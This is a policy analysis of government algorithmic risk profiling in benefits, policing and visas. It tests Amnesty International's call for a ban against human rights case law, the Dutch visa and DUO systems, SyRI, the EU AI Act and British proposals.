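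Mistakes of this kind can be fatal. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, VioGén rated the danger to Lobna Hemid as low in 2022, and the police accepted the result and sent her home without further protection. Her husband was released from custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. The same report says that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. One death cannot show whether officers would have done better without the system.

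Because researchers control the advice in an experiment, they can test whether people defer to it or simply agree with it. Amnesty cites a 2023 paper by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc when discussing automation bias, but the paper's results support Amnesty less clearly than the citation suggests. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This effect did not appear in the final experiment, whose 1,345 participants were civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

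A more worrying 2024 study by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make simulated hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. The participants followed a discriminatory program as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. People can therefore pass on a biased recommendation even if they trust computers no more than colleagues, because they may be unable to see the bias. An official who reviews one file at a time cannot see that the model has flagged too many migrants.

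Officials sometimes make the opposite mistake, as in Kentucky, where judges often set the risk scores aside. For review to be useful, officials need enough time, information and authority to disagree for good reasons. Amnesty reports cases in which officials could not override notifications they recognised as clear errors. To address these problems, Amsterdam planned to have one employee decide whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigate it and a third make the final decision. The city also prepared training and written instructions to prevent automation bias.

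Even perfect reviewers would not resolve Amnesty's main objection, because unequal treatment begins when the model selects someone. If Amsterdam's investigators had cleared every applicant whom the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged, nobody would have lost benefits unfairly. But 44 per cent of non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications would still have gone through a review, compared with 26 per cent of Dutch ones. Reviewers can't restore equality by finding cases the model missed, because they see only the people it flagged.

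The Dutch government considers risk selection to fall outside the EU's ban on fully automated decisions if meaningful human handling follows and certain other conditions are met, according to an answer published by the Tweede Kamer. This addresses who makes the decision, but not Amnesty's question about who has to undergo the review. The government adds that risk selection must still respect fundamental rights.

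How much this matters depends on what the review involves. If an official reads a file and drops a weak flag before contacting anyone, the person loses some privacy but may suffer little other harm. DUO's reviews went much further. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that officials visited almost 27,000 students between 2012 and 2023 to check where they lived, and accused almost 10,000 of them of fraud. About 17,000 students were therefore visited but not accused.

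## Whether risk profiling can pass the human rights test

A government breaks human rights law if it treats people differently on a protected ground, such as race or sex, and cannot justify the difference. Checking innocent students more often if they have a migration background is therefore not automatically illegal. Amnesty International claims that no government could ever justify risk profiling in law enforcement, social security or migration.

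### The test for discrimination

Amnesty relies mainly on three treaties. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) guarantees everyone equal protection of the law. It lists prohibited grounds of discrimination such as race, sex, religion and national origin, and ends the list with "other status". The article applies to everything a state regulates, including benefits. In 1987, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, found that the Netherlands had violated the article by requiring married women, but not married men, to prove they were breadwinners to get a certain unemployment benefit.

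Article 1 of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (ICERD) covers distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin that have the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's rights. Because effects count, a state can discriminate without intending to. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination only in connection with the convention's other rights, such as respect for private life. A later protocol removes that limit for countries that have ratified it, which include the Netherlands but not France or Sweden.

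Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected ground. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages one group and the state cannot justify it. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* gives the example of an employer who sets the same minimum height for men and women. EU directives forbid direct discrimination unless they list a specific exception, whereas Article 26 allows a state to try to justify either kind.

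Suppose only residents can claim a benefit, and the agency sends inspectors to the home of every claimant who spent more than four weeks abroad last year. The inspectors visit 600 of the 2,000 claimants with a migration background (30 per cent) and 400 of the other 8,000 (5 per cent). Although the rule does not mention origin, the agency has treated the groups differently in a way linked to ethnic origin, so it has to justify the visits.

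A court would ask whether the agency has a legitimate aim, and paying benefits only to people who qualify is one. It would then ask whether the visits are suitable, meaning they help achieve that aim. They probably do if long absences often lead to wrong payments. But the visits are necessary only if no less discriminatory method would work. If a letter asking for travel dates would settle most cases, the agency could not defend starting with a home visit. Finally, the court would consider proportionality, weighing what the visits achieve against the harm they do to the people visited and their communities.

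The European Court of Human Rights applies this test more strictly to some grounds than to others. Treating people differently because of race or ethnicity requires "very weighty reasons", and in 2005 the court held that nothing could justify a difference in treatment based solely or decisively on ethnic origin. Amnesty describes the standard as "strict in theory, fatal in practice". Governments have more freedom to treat people differently because of their age or income.

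The 2007 case *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* shows how the test works for indirect discrimination. Czech authorities used psychological tests to decide which children to send to special schools, and Roma children ended up there far more often than others. The court accepted statistics as evidence of the disadvantage, so the government had to justify the disadvantage. The psychological tests could not justify it, partly because experts disputed them. Amnesty argues that risk models are just as disputed. The comparison fits a model that nobody has validated better than one whose results random checks have confirmed.

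### The Dutch visa profile

The Dutch foreign ministry has a visa profile that uses nationality to help decide which applications need a closer look. The profile is part of a system the ministry calls "information-supported decision-making". According to the minister's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), experts write simple if-then rules and the software does not learn by itself.

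Each profile combines at least three of seven characteristics: purpose of travel, nationality, age group, sex, place of application, marital status and occupation. It must include details of both the person and the application, so a profile can combine nationality, sex and purpose of travel, but not nationality, sex and age alone. Amnesty says the system scores every application, whereas the minister said some match no profile.

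The software also searches the ministry's records on the applicant and any employer or sponsor, then recommends that officials put the application on a fast, regular or intensive track. These records include information from other authorities about people who stayed illegally or applied for asylum after getting a visa, according to earlier answers published by the Tweede Kamer. Applying for asylum is lawful, so a profile based on these records may partly predict lawful conduct rather than rule-breaking.

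Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC revealed in 2023 that the system had profiled millions of applicants and the ministry's data protection officer had warned of possible ethnic discrimination. The officer said the algorithm sent all young men from Suriname to the intensive track, according to the news site Curaçao Chronicle. This could be true even though the ministry rules out profiles based only on age, sex and nationality, because a profile that added a common purpose of travel, such as visiting family, could still include most of these men.

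The Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision*, last changed in March 2025, lists the ministry's system as in use. It describes the impact as "minimal" because an official makes the decision and the advice is never a ground for refusal. But DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023) reported that the intensive track can mean long delays, which are a serious disadvantage for someone who wants to attend a funeral next week. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Bias experiment* (2024) tested whether seeing the track influences officials' decisions. That matters for refusals, but applicants are already treated differently when the software chooses their track.

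It is harder to show that this difference is based on race. Amnesty argues that the ministry groups people by origin when it uses nationality to estimate risk, and so makes "a de facto distinction on the grounds of race". That conclusion does not directly follow, since a rule about Surinamese passports applies equally to Surinamese citizens of African, Indian and Javanese descent.

A 2021 ruling by the International Court of Justice also makes Amnesty's argument more difficult. In a case brought by Qatar against the United Arab Emirates, the court held that "national origin" in ICERD does not include a person's current nationality. Amnesty does not address this ruling in its discussion of the visa profile. It cites another clause of ICERD, which bars states' nationality laws from discriminating against any particular nationality.

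A claimant could still argue that the profile discriminates indirectly by race. In *Biao v. Denmark* (2016), the Strasbourg court considered a rule that made it easier for people who had been Danish citizens for at least 28 years to bring a foreign spouse to Denmark. The rule mentioned only citizenship, but it mainly disadvantaged Danes of foreign origin, and the court found indirect ethnic discrimination. A similar case against the visa profile would need evidence that people of certain origins are much more likely to end up on the intensive track. The claimant would probably also have to be a relative in the Netherlands, because the court held in 2020 that applying for a visa at an embassy does not bring someone abroad under the convention's protection.

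Amnesty could also rely on Article 26 without showing that the profile distinguishes by race. In 1989, the Human Rights Committee considered a complaint from retired Senegalese soldiers who had served in the French army and received lower pensions than French veterans. It found no evidence of racial discrimination, but held that nationality counted as "other status" and that France had violated Article 26. It also rejected administrative inconvenience and possible abuse as justifications. This is a firmer basis for a complaint, although a government can more easily justify using nationality to decide visas than to set soldiers' pensions.

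The ministry argues that nationality is unavoidable in this field because EU law uses it to determine who needs a visa. The Landsadvocaat's *Gebruik nationaliteitsgegevens bij visumaanvraag, n.a.v. advies FG en onderzoek AP* (2023), a memo from the law firm that represents the Dutch state, cites a European Commission handbook that lists nationality among the factors determining how closely officials should examine an application. It also points out that businesses in some countries offer to help people get visas by fraud.

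This evidence supports examining some applications more closely, but it does not show that the ministry needs to use nationality. If dishonest businesses operate in a particular city, the place of application may identify their customers better than a passport does, and the ministry already uses the place of application. A Surinamese citizen who applies in London has no obvious connection with a visa business in Paramaribo. The data protection officer objected more broadly, according to the memo, that the ministry had shown at most a correlation between nationality and risk.

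As a precaution, the state's lawyers advised the ministry to treat nationality as data about race or ethnicity under privacy law, because visa files combine it with a photograph and country of birth. They still denied that the profile was discriminatory, but admitted that the legal basis would be more convincing if the EU's Visa Code explicitly mentioned this use of nationality. A 2021 EU regulation does provide for risk indicators that combine nationality with characteristics such as age group and sex.

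Both the minister and the lawyers cited *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the Netherlands*, a case Amnesty won on appeal. It concerned border checks in which the Dutch military police partly relied on appearance to decide whom to stop. A lower court had rejected the claims, but The Hague Court of Appeal (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2023) found that the state had not shown very weighty reasons for the practice and banned any selection based even partly on race.

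The minister said the ruling allowed officials to distinguish by nationality if this was relevant to deciding a visa application correctly. The judges did describe nationality as a legal category that cannot normally be inferred from a person's appearance, but they did not review the visa profile. The state's own lawyers noted that selecting people by skin colour differs from considering nationality in visa applications.

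The ministry also asked outside privacy advisers for a second opinion, *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (Terstegge and Hutter, 2022). According to a passage quoted in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024), they said they could not tell whether the algorithm was biased without further statistical research. They considered the process fair only if the algorithm was unbiased, which is weak support for a system the ministry had used for years.

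The Dutch Data Protection Authority summoned the minister in May 2023 and asked about the legal basis, necessity and proportionality of the system. Amnesty's account of the visa profile mentions no ruling or regulator's finding against it. Amnesty says in one chapter that the system violates the prohibition of discrimination and in another that it "appears to be in violation". The second wording is better supported. If a court decided that the profile distinguished by race, the ministry would probably lose on the evidence it has published. Otherwise, much would depend on whether nationality adds anything useful beyond the place of application and the applicant's own record.

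### From past discrimination to inherent discrimination

The visa profile could fail the test without showing that every risk profile must. Amnesty's argument for that wider conclusion can be set out in six steps:

1. Data about people reflect past inequality, so any profile based on them will select marginalised groups more often.
2. This is a difference in treatment on a prohibited ground, and where the ground is race, only very weighty reasons can justify it.
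3. Saving money and catching more offenders are not good enough reasons, and a correlation does not show that profiling reduces offences.
4. Governments can use less discriminatory methods, such as random checks.
5. Selection treats people as suspects because of the group they belong to, and neither technical changes nor human review can undo this.
6. The harm therefore always outweighs the benefit.

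When it published the report, Amnesty International said, "It is impossible to design an objective or neutral risk profiling algorithm." The claim is reasonable, but the law does not require perfect neutrality. Almost every government rule affects some groups more than others. An income tax, for example, affects men and women differently if they earn different amounts. Courts therefore ask how large the disadvantage is and whether the government can justify it.

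A profile also doesn't necessarily disadvantage every minority. Turkish speakers, for instance, were under-represented in Rotterdam's high-risk group. If a profile mainly selects people because they are poor or young, a court may apply a less strict test than it would for race. Amnesty would probably answer that poverty and race overlap so much that a profile based on one usually affects the other. This is often true, but a court would need evidence about the particular system.

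Amnesty also argues that every risk profile is too broad because it selects innocent people, and too narrow because it misses guilty ones. It concludes that risk profiling is "inherently at odds with" the right to equality. But random selection usually does worse on both counts. In the invented city, the same number of random checks would select more innocent people than the model did and miss 532 frauds instead of 120. Amnesty's argument would therefore also rule out random selection, which it recommends.

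Amnesty's better defence of random selection is that it does not classify people. Everyone has the same chance of being checked, so the state has no difference in treatment to justify.

The comparison also matters for necessity, because a less discriminatory method only counts as an alternative if it can achieve the aim. Amnesty cites the legal scholar Janneke Gerards's example of a school that bans headscarves during gym lessons to prevent accidents. Elastic sports headscarves might be slightly less safe than a ban but still preferable because they respect pupils' religion. In the same way, a government might have to accept that random checks find somewhat less fraud. But DUO would have needed many times more random checks to find the same number of problems, and each extra home visit would have interfered with someone's privacy. A court could reasonably conclude that so many visits would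 go too far, or that DUO should have started with letters.

Amnesty's conclusion about proportionality is stronger than its evidence. It describes the effectiveness of risk profiling as "at best, subject to debate" and cites "overarching doubts" about it. If the state has to justify a difference in treatment, such doubts may be enough for it to lose a case, but they don't rule out an agency producing better evidence. Amnesty itself says policymakers should define what they want to achieve, explain how predictions would help, and show that acting on them produces the intended benefits. An agency that did all this for one system would have answered some of the doubts on which Amnesty's general conclusion depends.

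Amnesty's claim that accurate statistics cannot justify unequal treatment has considerable support when a protected characteristic, such as sex, is an input. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice ruled against letting insurers charge men and women different premiums indefinitely, even though the difference could be statistically accurate. But the European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still allow car insurers to consider engine size, which affects risk in its own right, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars.

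Amnesty also quotes the legal scholar Sonja Starr on the United States Supreme Court, which has rejected group statistics as a defence of sex and race discrimination. Those rulings are less relevant to neutral inputs, because the American constitution's equality clause generally does not forbid a neutral rule just because its effects are unequal.

Amnesty adds that the Inter-American and African human rights courts have found a violation every time they applied the stricter test to a suspect ground such as race. Such treatment is therefore hard to defend once a claimant has proved it. But people are more likely to take strong cases to court, so the record is weak evidence of how many risk profiles would fail.

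Amnesty objects that risk profiling treats people as suspects, and this objection depends less than its others on evidence about particular systems. A claimant who has done nothing unusual can be investigated because other people with similar lives broke the rules. Better data could make this less common but would not end it. If human rights law always forbade investigating people on this basis, Amnesty would not need to show that every model was inaccurate or racially biased. The judgments on SyRI, air passengers and police stops show how far courts have accepted that principle.

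### SyRI and its secret risk model

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch system for detecting benefit, tax and labour fraud. Public bodies could combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, debts, housing and benefits. Software compared the data with a risk model and produced reports on people who might deserve investigation. The authorities used it in projects focused on particular neighbourhoods. Before the trial, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty warned the court that concern about "welfare cheats" might reflect prejudice against poor people and migrants more than the actual amount of fraud.

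In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and people did not automatically learn that the software had processed their data. The judges could not check whether the model was reliable or whether it discriminated against people with low incomes or a migration background. They concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The government did not appeal.

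The judges forbade the use of SyRI under that legislation, but accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments should be able to use new technology for it. They treated discrimination as a danger that the safeguards had to address, without deciding that SyRI had discriminated. Amnesty fairly calls the ruling a landmark, but the court's reasoning supports openness and independent checks more than it supports a ban on all profiling. Amnesty would probably reply, correctly, that publishing an unfair model does not make it fair, but publishing a model does allow others to test it, and the judges objected largely because SyRI's could not be tested.

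### Air passenger data

The EU Court of Justice considered a much larger profiling system in June 2022. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines give governments passenger data, such as travel dates, itineraries, payment details and luggage. Police units compare the data with databases and with criteria meant to identify people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

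The court upheld the directive but interpreted it very strictly. Governments may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime that has an objective link with air travel. They may not cover every flight within the EU unless they face a real terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and they may not keep every passenger's data for five years. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human involvement.

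Automated profiling can continue if officials set specific, reliable criteria in advance and review them regularly. An official has to examine each match before the authorities act on it. The criteria may not use race, religion or certain other sensitive characteristics, or put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage.

According to the judgment, officials who reviewed the software's matches in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six people it identified had been matched falsely. These figures combine matches with databases and matches with risk criteria, so they don't show how well the criteria worked alone. The court said that so many errors limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because it had still helped to identify passengers who posed a risk.

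This is hard to reconcile with Amnesty's view that an error rate above 60 per cent makes a profile a severe operational failure. The court accepted a higher rate, though for a system aimed at much more serious offences than misuse of a student grant. A passenger cleared by an official at a desk may also never notice the match, whereas DUO's investigators went to students' homes.

The case mainly concerned privacy and data protection, under Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, although the court also considered the ban on discrimination in Article 21. Amnesty would probably note that the judges did not apply the "very weighty reasons" test to evidence of racial disparities. This limits what the judgment proves, but the court would hardly have required criteria that avoid indirect discrimination if it had thought this impossible. It did not test whether any government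 had managed it.

The ruling leaves some doubt about models that learn from data once and then stay fixed, because the judges objected specifically to systems that change themselves. They also worried that people could not challenge a match if nobody could explain it. Fixed if-then rules, like those in the Dutch visa system, would meet this concern more easily than Rotterdam's 500 decision trees.

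### Police stops in Switzerland and France

Two recent Strasbourg judgments deal directly with discrimination, though neither involved software. Police stopped Mohamed Wa Baile at Zurich's main railway station in 2015 and searched him after he refused to identify himself. An officer later explained the stop by saying that Wa Baile had looked away. In February 2024, the court found that Switzerland had violated Article 14 in combination with the right to private life. Swiss courts had failed to examine properly whether race had played a role, and the government had not rebutted the presumption that it had. The court also found that Switzerland had denied him an effective remedy.

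The judgment forbids racially discriminatory identity checks but allows checks that police can justify on objective grounds. Amnesty emphasises that, according to the court, a state must give its officers clear rules and safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The judges also referred to a European anti-racism body's recommendation that police should have reasonable suspicion before they check someone. That standard comes close to Amnesty's demand for individual evidence, but the court did not impose a general ban on checks without suspicion.

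In *Seydi and Others v. France* (June 2025), six men of African or North African origin complained about identity checks. Police had stopped one of them, Karim Touil, three times in ten days. The government could not give an objective reason for those stops, so the court found a violation of Article 14 together with the right to private life. It found no violation in the other five cases. National statistics on racial profiling were not enough to show that race had motivated a particular stop.

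Amnesty cites *Seydi* as an example of judges' reluctance to accept statistical evidence, but the Czech school case may be a better guide for risk profiling. Police officers decide separately whether to stop each person, so national figures are weak evidence about any one stop. A risk model applies the same rules to thousands of people, and its selection rates directly measure the practice a claimant is challenging. If an agency publishes those rates, a claimant could have much stronger evidence than the five men who lost in *Seydi*.

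### Conditions instead of a general prohibition

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an official equality body, also accepts that some risk profiling may be lawful. In January 2025 it published a framework for assessing risk profiles. Under the framework, as quoted by Amnesty, authorities should compare a profile with random checks to see whether it finds more violations. Amnesty objects that this confuses predicting violations with reducing them, and ignores who bears the burden of false positives.

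Amnesty is right that a higher hit rate is not enough to make a profile lawful. A profile based on ethnicity might find more violations than random checks and still be unlawful. But outperforming random checks is a useful minimum requirement, since a profile that fails to do so gives a government no reason to treat people unequally.

Legal scholars also describe the existing rules as conditional. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a survey of European law, explains that whether a state can justify indirect discrimination depends on all the circumstances and requires a "nuanced proportionality test". *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) also finds no "clear black-and-white rule" against indirect discrimination. Neither paper responds to Amnesty, and both consider this uncertainty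 a weakness of the law. They contradict the idea that current law already forbids risk profiling altogether, but they also give lawmakers a reason to write clearer rules.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer raised a deeper objection in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, arguing that even evidence about an individual depends on generalisations. A jury believes an eyewitness, for example, partly because people who say they saw something are usually right. If so, the difference between individual evidence and a statistical profile is less sharp than Amnesty suggests. Amnesty cites Schauer for the point that governments could hardly function without generalisations, but it considers generalisations unacceptable when they cause serious harm or conflict with fundamental rights.

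Amnesty can also answer that an eyewitness describes something the suspect did, while a postcode or family size does not. This is a good reason to treat eyewitness evidence and profiling differently, even if both involve probability. The distinction is harder to apply when an agency uses a claimant's conduct, such as repeatedly lowering income figures an employer reported. Many honest people may have good reasons to do this, but it is more closely related to a possible wrong payment than age or nationality is.

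Amnesty writes that justification depends on "the specific details of the case at hand", but maintains that courts can reject whole categories of reasons, as they have with stereotypes and administrative inconvenience. Courts have also condemned racial profiling as a whole practice. But they would have to go well beyond the judgments on SyRI and air passengers to condemn all risk profiling in the same way.

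Amnesty could also reply that courts can examine a system only after someone has discovered it and found the evidence to challenge it, and by then it may have harmed thousands of people. Secrecy made the models in Rotterdam and Sweden harder to discover. This is a strong argument for lawmakers to act before a court does, but it doesn't show that human rights law already forbids every system they might ban.

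## What a ban would add to existing law and what could replace profiling

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already bans some forms of risk profiling, and most of the article's bans took effect on 2 February 2025. They cover much less than the ban Amnesty International proposes, because each applies only if several conditions are met.

### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act forbids AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of the person's traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the article does not outlaw crime prediction as such.

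The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on the word "solely". In the Commission's view, police may not predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. They probably also may not rate a child as a future offender because a brother or friend has a high score. But a judge deciding on pre-trial detention may use a tool trained on criminal histories, age, income and employment. To stop agencies from avoiding the ban by adding a token input, the Commission requires any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". It leaves the rest to case-by-case assessment.

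The article does not cover predictions about places, unless the police use a place's score to profile someone who lives there. It also does not cover administrative offences, such as minor traffic offences and many tax irregularities. Amnesty's proposed ban would cover predictions about places, and its definition of risk profiling includes breaches of any law or rule.

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) matters more for benefits. It forbids scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. The Commission counts singling people out for extra inspections as unfavourable treatment. The score doesn't have to be the only cause of the inspection, so an agency cannot avoid the ban just by having an official review the result.

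The Commission's examples of prohibited scoring include a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. But the Commission accepts that an agency could estimate this risk from data that it lawfully collected and needs to allocate the benefit. EU law thus restricts which data an agency may use, whereas Amnesty rejects such profiling whatever data it uses.

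Another of the Commission's examples closely resembles DUO's profile for checking Dutch student grants. The example is an AI system that uses family status or level of education to look for fraud in student housing grants. Yet the AI Act might not have stopped DUO, because DUO's profile consisted of three simple rules and the act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Amnesty's ban would cover such systems.

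Amnesty's proposed ban leaves out child protection, where EU law goes further. The Commission's list of prohibited systems includes one that profiles families to find children at risk, if officials then take children away over minor lapses such as occasionally missed doctors' appointments.

### High-risk systems and the delay

A system that Article 5 allows may still count as "high-risk" under Annex III of the act. The annex includes systems that assess a person's risk of offending, their eligibility for essential benefits, or whether they pose a security or migration risk when entering the EU. Developers and users of these systems have to manage risks, check data quality and arrange human oversight, and public bodies generally have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Human involvement does not take a system out of this category, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines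 classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of guidance that the Commission drafted in May 2026.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. Under the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already in use by then generally have to comply only after a significant redesign, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public agency that introduces a model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

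The delay was partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply. They had published only one by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The July amendment also added two bans to Article 5, on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material, but none on profiling. Negotiators had reached a provisional agreement in May, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reported, and Amnesty published its report in June, so the omission was not a rejection of Amnesty's call.

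The amendment may also make discrimination easier to find. It allows developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Auditors of benefit systems have often lacked such data. However, the new article does not require most agencies to look for bias.

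It is also unclear whether the high-risk category covers every fraud score. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to systems that evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. A score that selects claims for inspection does none of these things directly. The European Commission excludes software that only recommends which official should assess an application, and an agency might argue that sending a claim to a fraud inspector is similar. That argument is weak because choosing an official for an application that somebody has to assess anyway is different from choosing whom to investigate. Amnesty's ban would make the argument irrelevant.

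### Data protection and the Council of Europe's treaty

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, whether they are made by AI or by simple rules. In the SCHUFA case, a bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

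Without this ruling, SCHUFA could have argued that it made no decision, and the bank could have argued that its decision was not automated. The same reasoning could apply to a public agency whose inspectors nearly always follow a score. But the court did not say how often inspectors would have to follow the score, and Article 22 would apply only if being selected for a check affected people significantly enough. Governments can also authorise automated decisions by law if they provide suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore often gives people a right to human review, whereas Amnesty wants to prevent profiling from selecting them at all.

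Police work falls mainly under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11(3) forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity. In principle, this already covers much of the harm Amnesty describes, but someone has to find out that the police are using a system and then show that it discriminates. Under a ban, showing that the police were using it would be enough.

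The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it that day. Countries that join have to assess risks to human rights, make remedies available, and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty itself does not ban any use of AI, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Amnesty could use it to press a government to explain why it rejects a ban, but the treaty does not require the government to accept one.

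### A police, a benefits and a visa system

Suppose a police force scores everyone it has arrested in the past five years on how likely they are to commit a violent crime. The software uses age, address, associates and previous convictions, and officers visit the 100 people with the highest scores. The system would probably break the EU's ban on predictions based solely on profiling if it left out the convictions. Because it includes them, the force could argue that it also relies on verified facts. The counterargument is that an old conviction doesn't link anyone to a new crime. If the force won, the system would be legal but classed as high-risk. Amnesty's ban would forbid the system with or without the convictions.

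If the force scored streets instead, the EU's ban would not apply. The high-risk police uses listed in Annex III mainly concern individuals and evidence, so a purely place-based system might not have to meet the duties for high-risk systems either. This is one of the largest gaps that Amnesty's proposal would fill.

The French family benefits fund, CNAF, uses a score to predict overpayments, most of which are not crimes, so the EU's ban on crime prediction hardly applies. CNAF also uses data that it needs to calculate benefits, and the Commission's guidance on social scoring seems to allow this. The best argument against CNAF under existing European rules on automated decisions probably rests on the SCHUFA ruling, because inspectors check almost everyone with the very highest scores.

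Amnesty clearly wants to stop CNAF's system, but CNAF has a possible defence because the ban's social security clause refers to future "fraud or misuse" and to past fraud, whereas CNAF says it looks for errors. Amnesty could reply that its list of prohibited uses is a minimum and that its definition of risk profiling covers breaches of any rule. A lawmaker who wanted a ban to cover CNAF's score would still do better to mention errors and overpayments explicitly.

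The ban would make the clearest difference to the Dutch visa profile. Experts write its if-then rules, so the profile probably does not count as AI under the act. Even if it did, EU law would treat it as high-risk and allow it. The GDPR applies, but the foreign ministry can answer an objection under Article 22 by pointing to the official who decides each application. Amnesty's proposal names both rule-based systems and predictions that someone will overstay a visa, so the ministry would have little basis for arguing that the ban does not cover the profile.

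### Police AI and the debate in Britain

The EU's AI Act does not apply to British public authorities, and Britain has no general AI law. Parliament loosened the British version of Article 22 in 2025. Automated decisions are now easier to justify if people can contest them and ask for human intervention, although stricter rules apply to sensitive data.

The government is expanding police use of AI. In January 2026 the Home Office announced £140 million over three years for a programme called PoliceAI, Computer Weekly reported. Part of the money is for 40 live facial recognition units, which identify people and do not predict offences, so the sum does not measure spending on risk profiling. A Ministry of Justice project to predict who might commit murder, revealed by the campaign group Statewatch, is closer to risk profiling. The ministry said in 2025 that the project was only for research,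 but Amnesty's ban would still cover it because the ban includes development as well as use.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and a single regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee says the government has concentrated on economic growth, although it has also taken steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security. The committee had heard evidence about prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people.

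The committee would prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI, require prior approval for others that could seriously harm human rights, and set lighter rules for low-risk systems. The UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) lists "inappropriate use of profiling" among the possible bans and leaves the details to a public consultation. The word "inappropriate" implies that some profiling is acceptable, so the committee has not endorsed Amnesty's position. It agrees with Amnesty, however, that having a "human in the loop" is not enough to make human involvement meaningful.

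The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which had two months to respond. The committee's proposal would also leave the hardest question, which kinds of profiling to ban, to the consultation. A ban on only discriminatory profiling would add little to existing equality law, but banning all predictions of offending would end some tools that prisons and probation services use every day.

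### Who else wants a ban

Amnesty's proposal continues a campaign that began while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. In 2022 the criminal justice organisation Fair Trials, European Digital Rights and dozens of other groups called for a ban on predictive systems in policing and criminal justice. They argued that these systems undermine the presumption of innocence and repeat the discrimination in police records.

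They largely persuaded the European Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for a ban that left out the word "solely" and covered administrative offences as well as crimes. National governments wanted more freedom for law enforcement, and the final act was much narrower. Amnesty's proposal on policing is less radical than it may seem, because an elected parliament has already supported something similar. But the vote did not cover all risk profiling in benefits and migration.

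The European Commission defends regulated use of AI risk profiling. It says crime prediction can make police forces more efficient, especially those with few resources, and help them prevent offences. It also warns that old crime data can reinforce bias and lead officials to overlook important facts about a person. It accepts that checking whether benefits were paid to the right people is a legitimate aim. Police efficiency, crime prevention and correct payments are reasons to want some way of choosing whom to check, but they do not show that a particular score works.

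The most direct reply to Amnesty came from Algorithm Audit, which defends profiling if it meets strict conditions. Computer Weekly's article on Amnesty's call quotes no government. Most official arguments for profiling come from agencies defending their own systems, as CNAF has done in court and British police chiefs did in 2025.

### Random checks, matched records and simpler rules

Amnesty suggests several ways to prevent wrong payments without profiling but does not compare their results. How they compare depends on why the payments are wrong.

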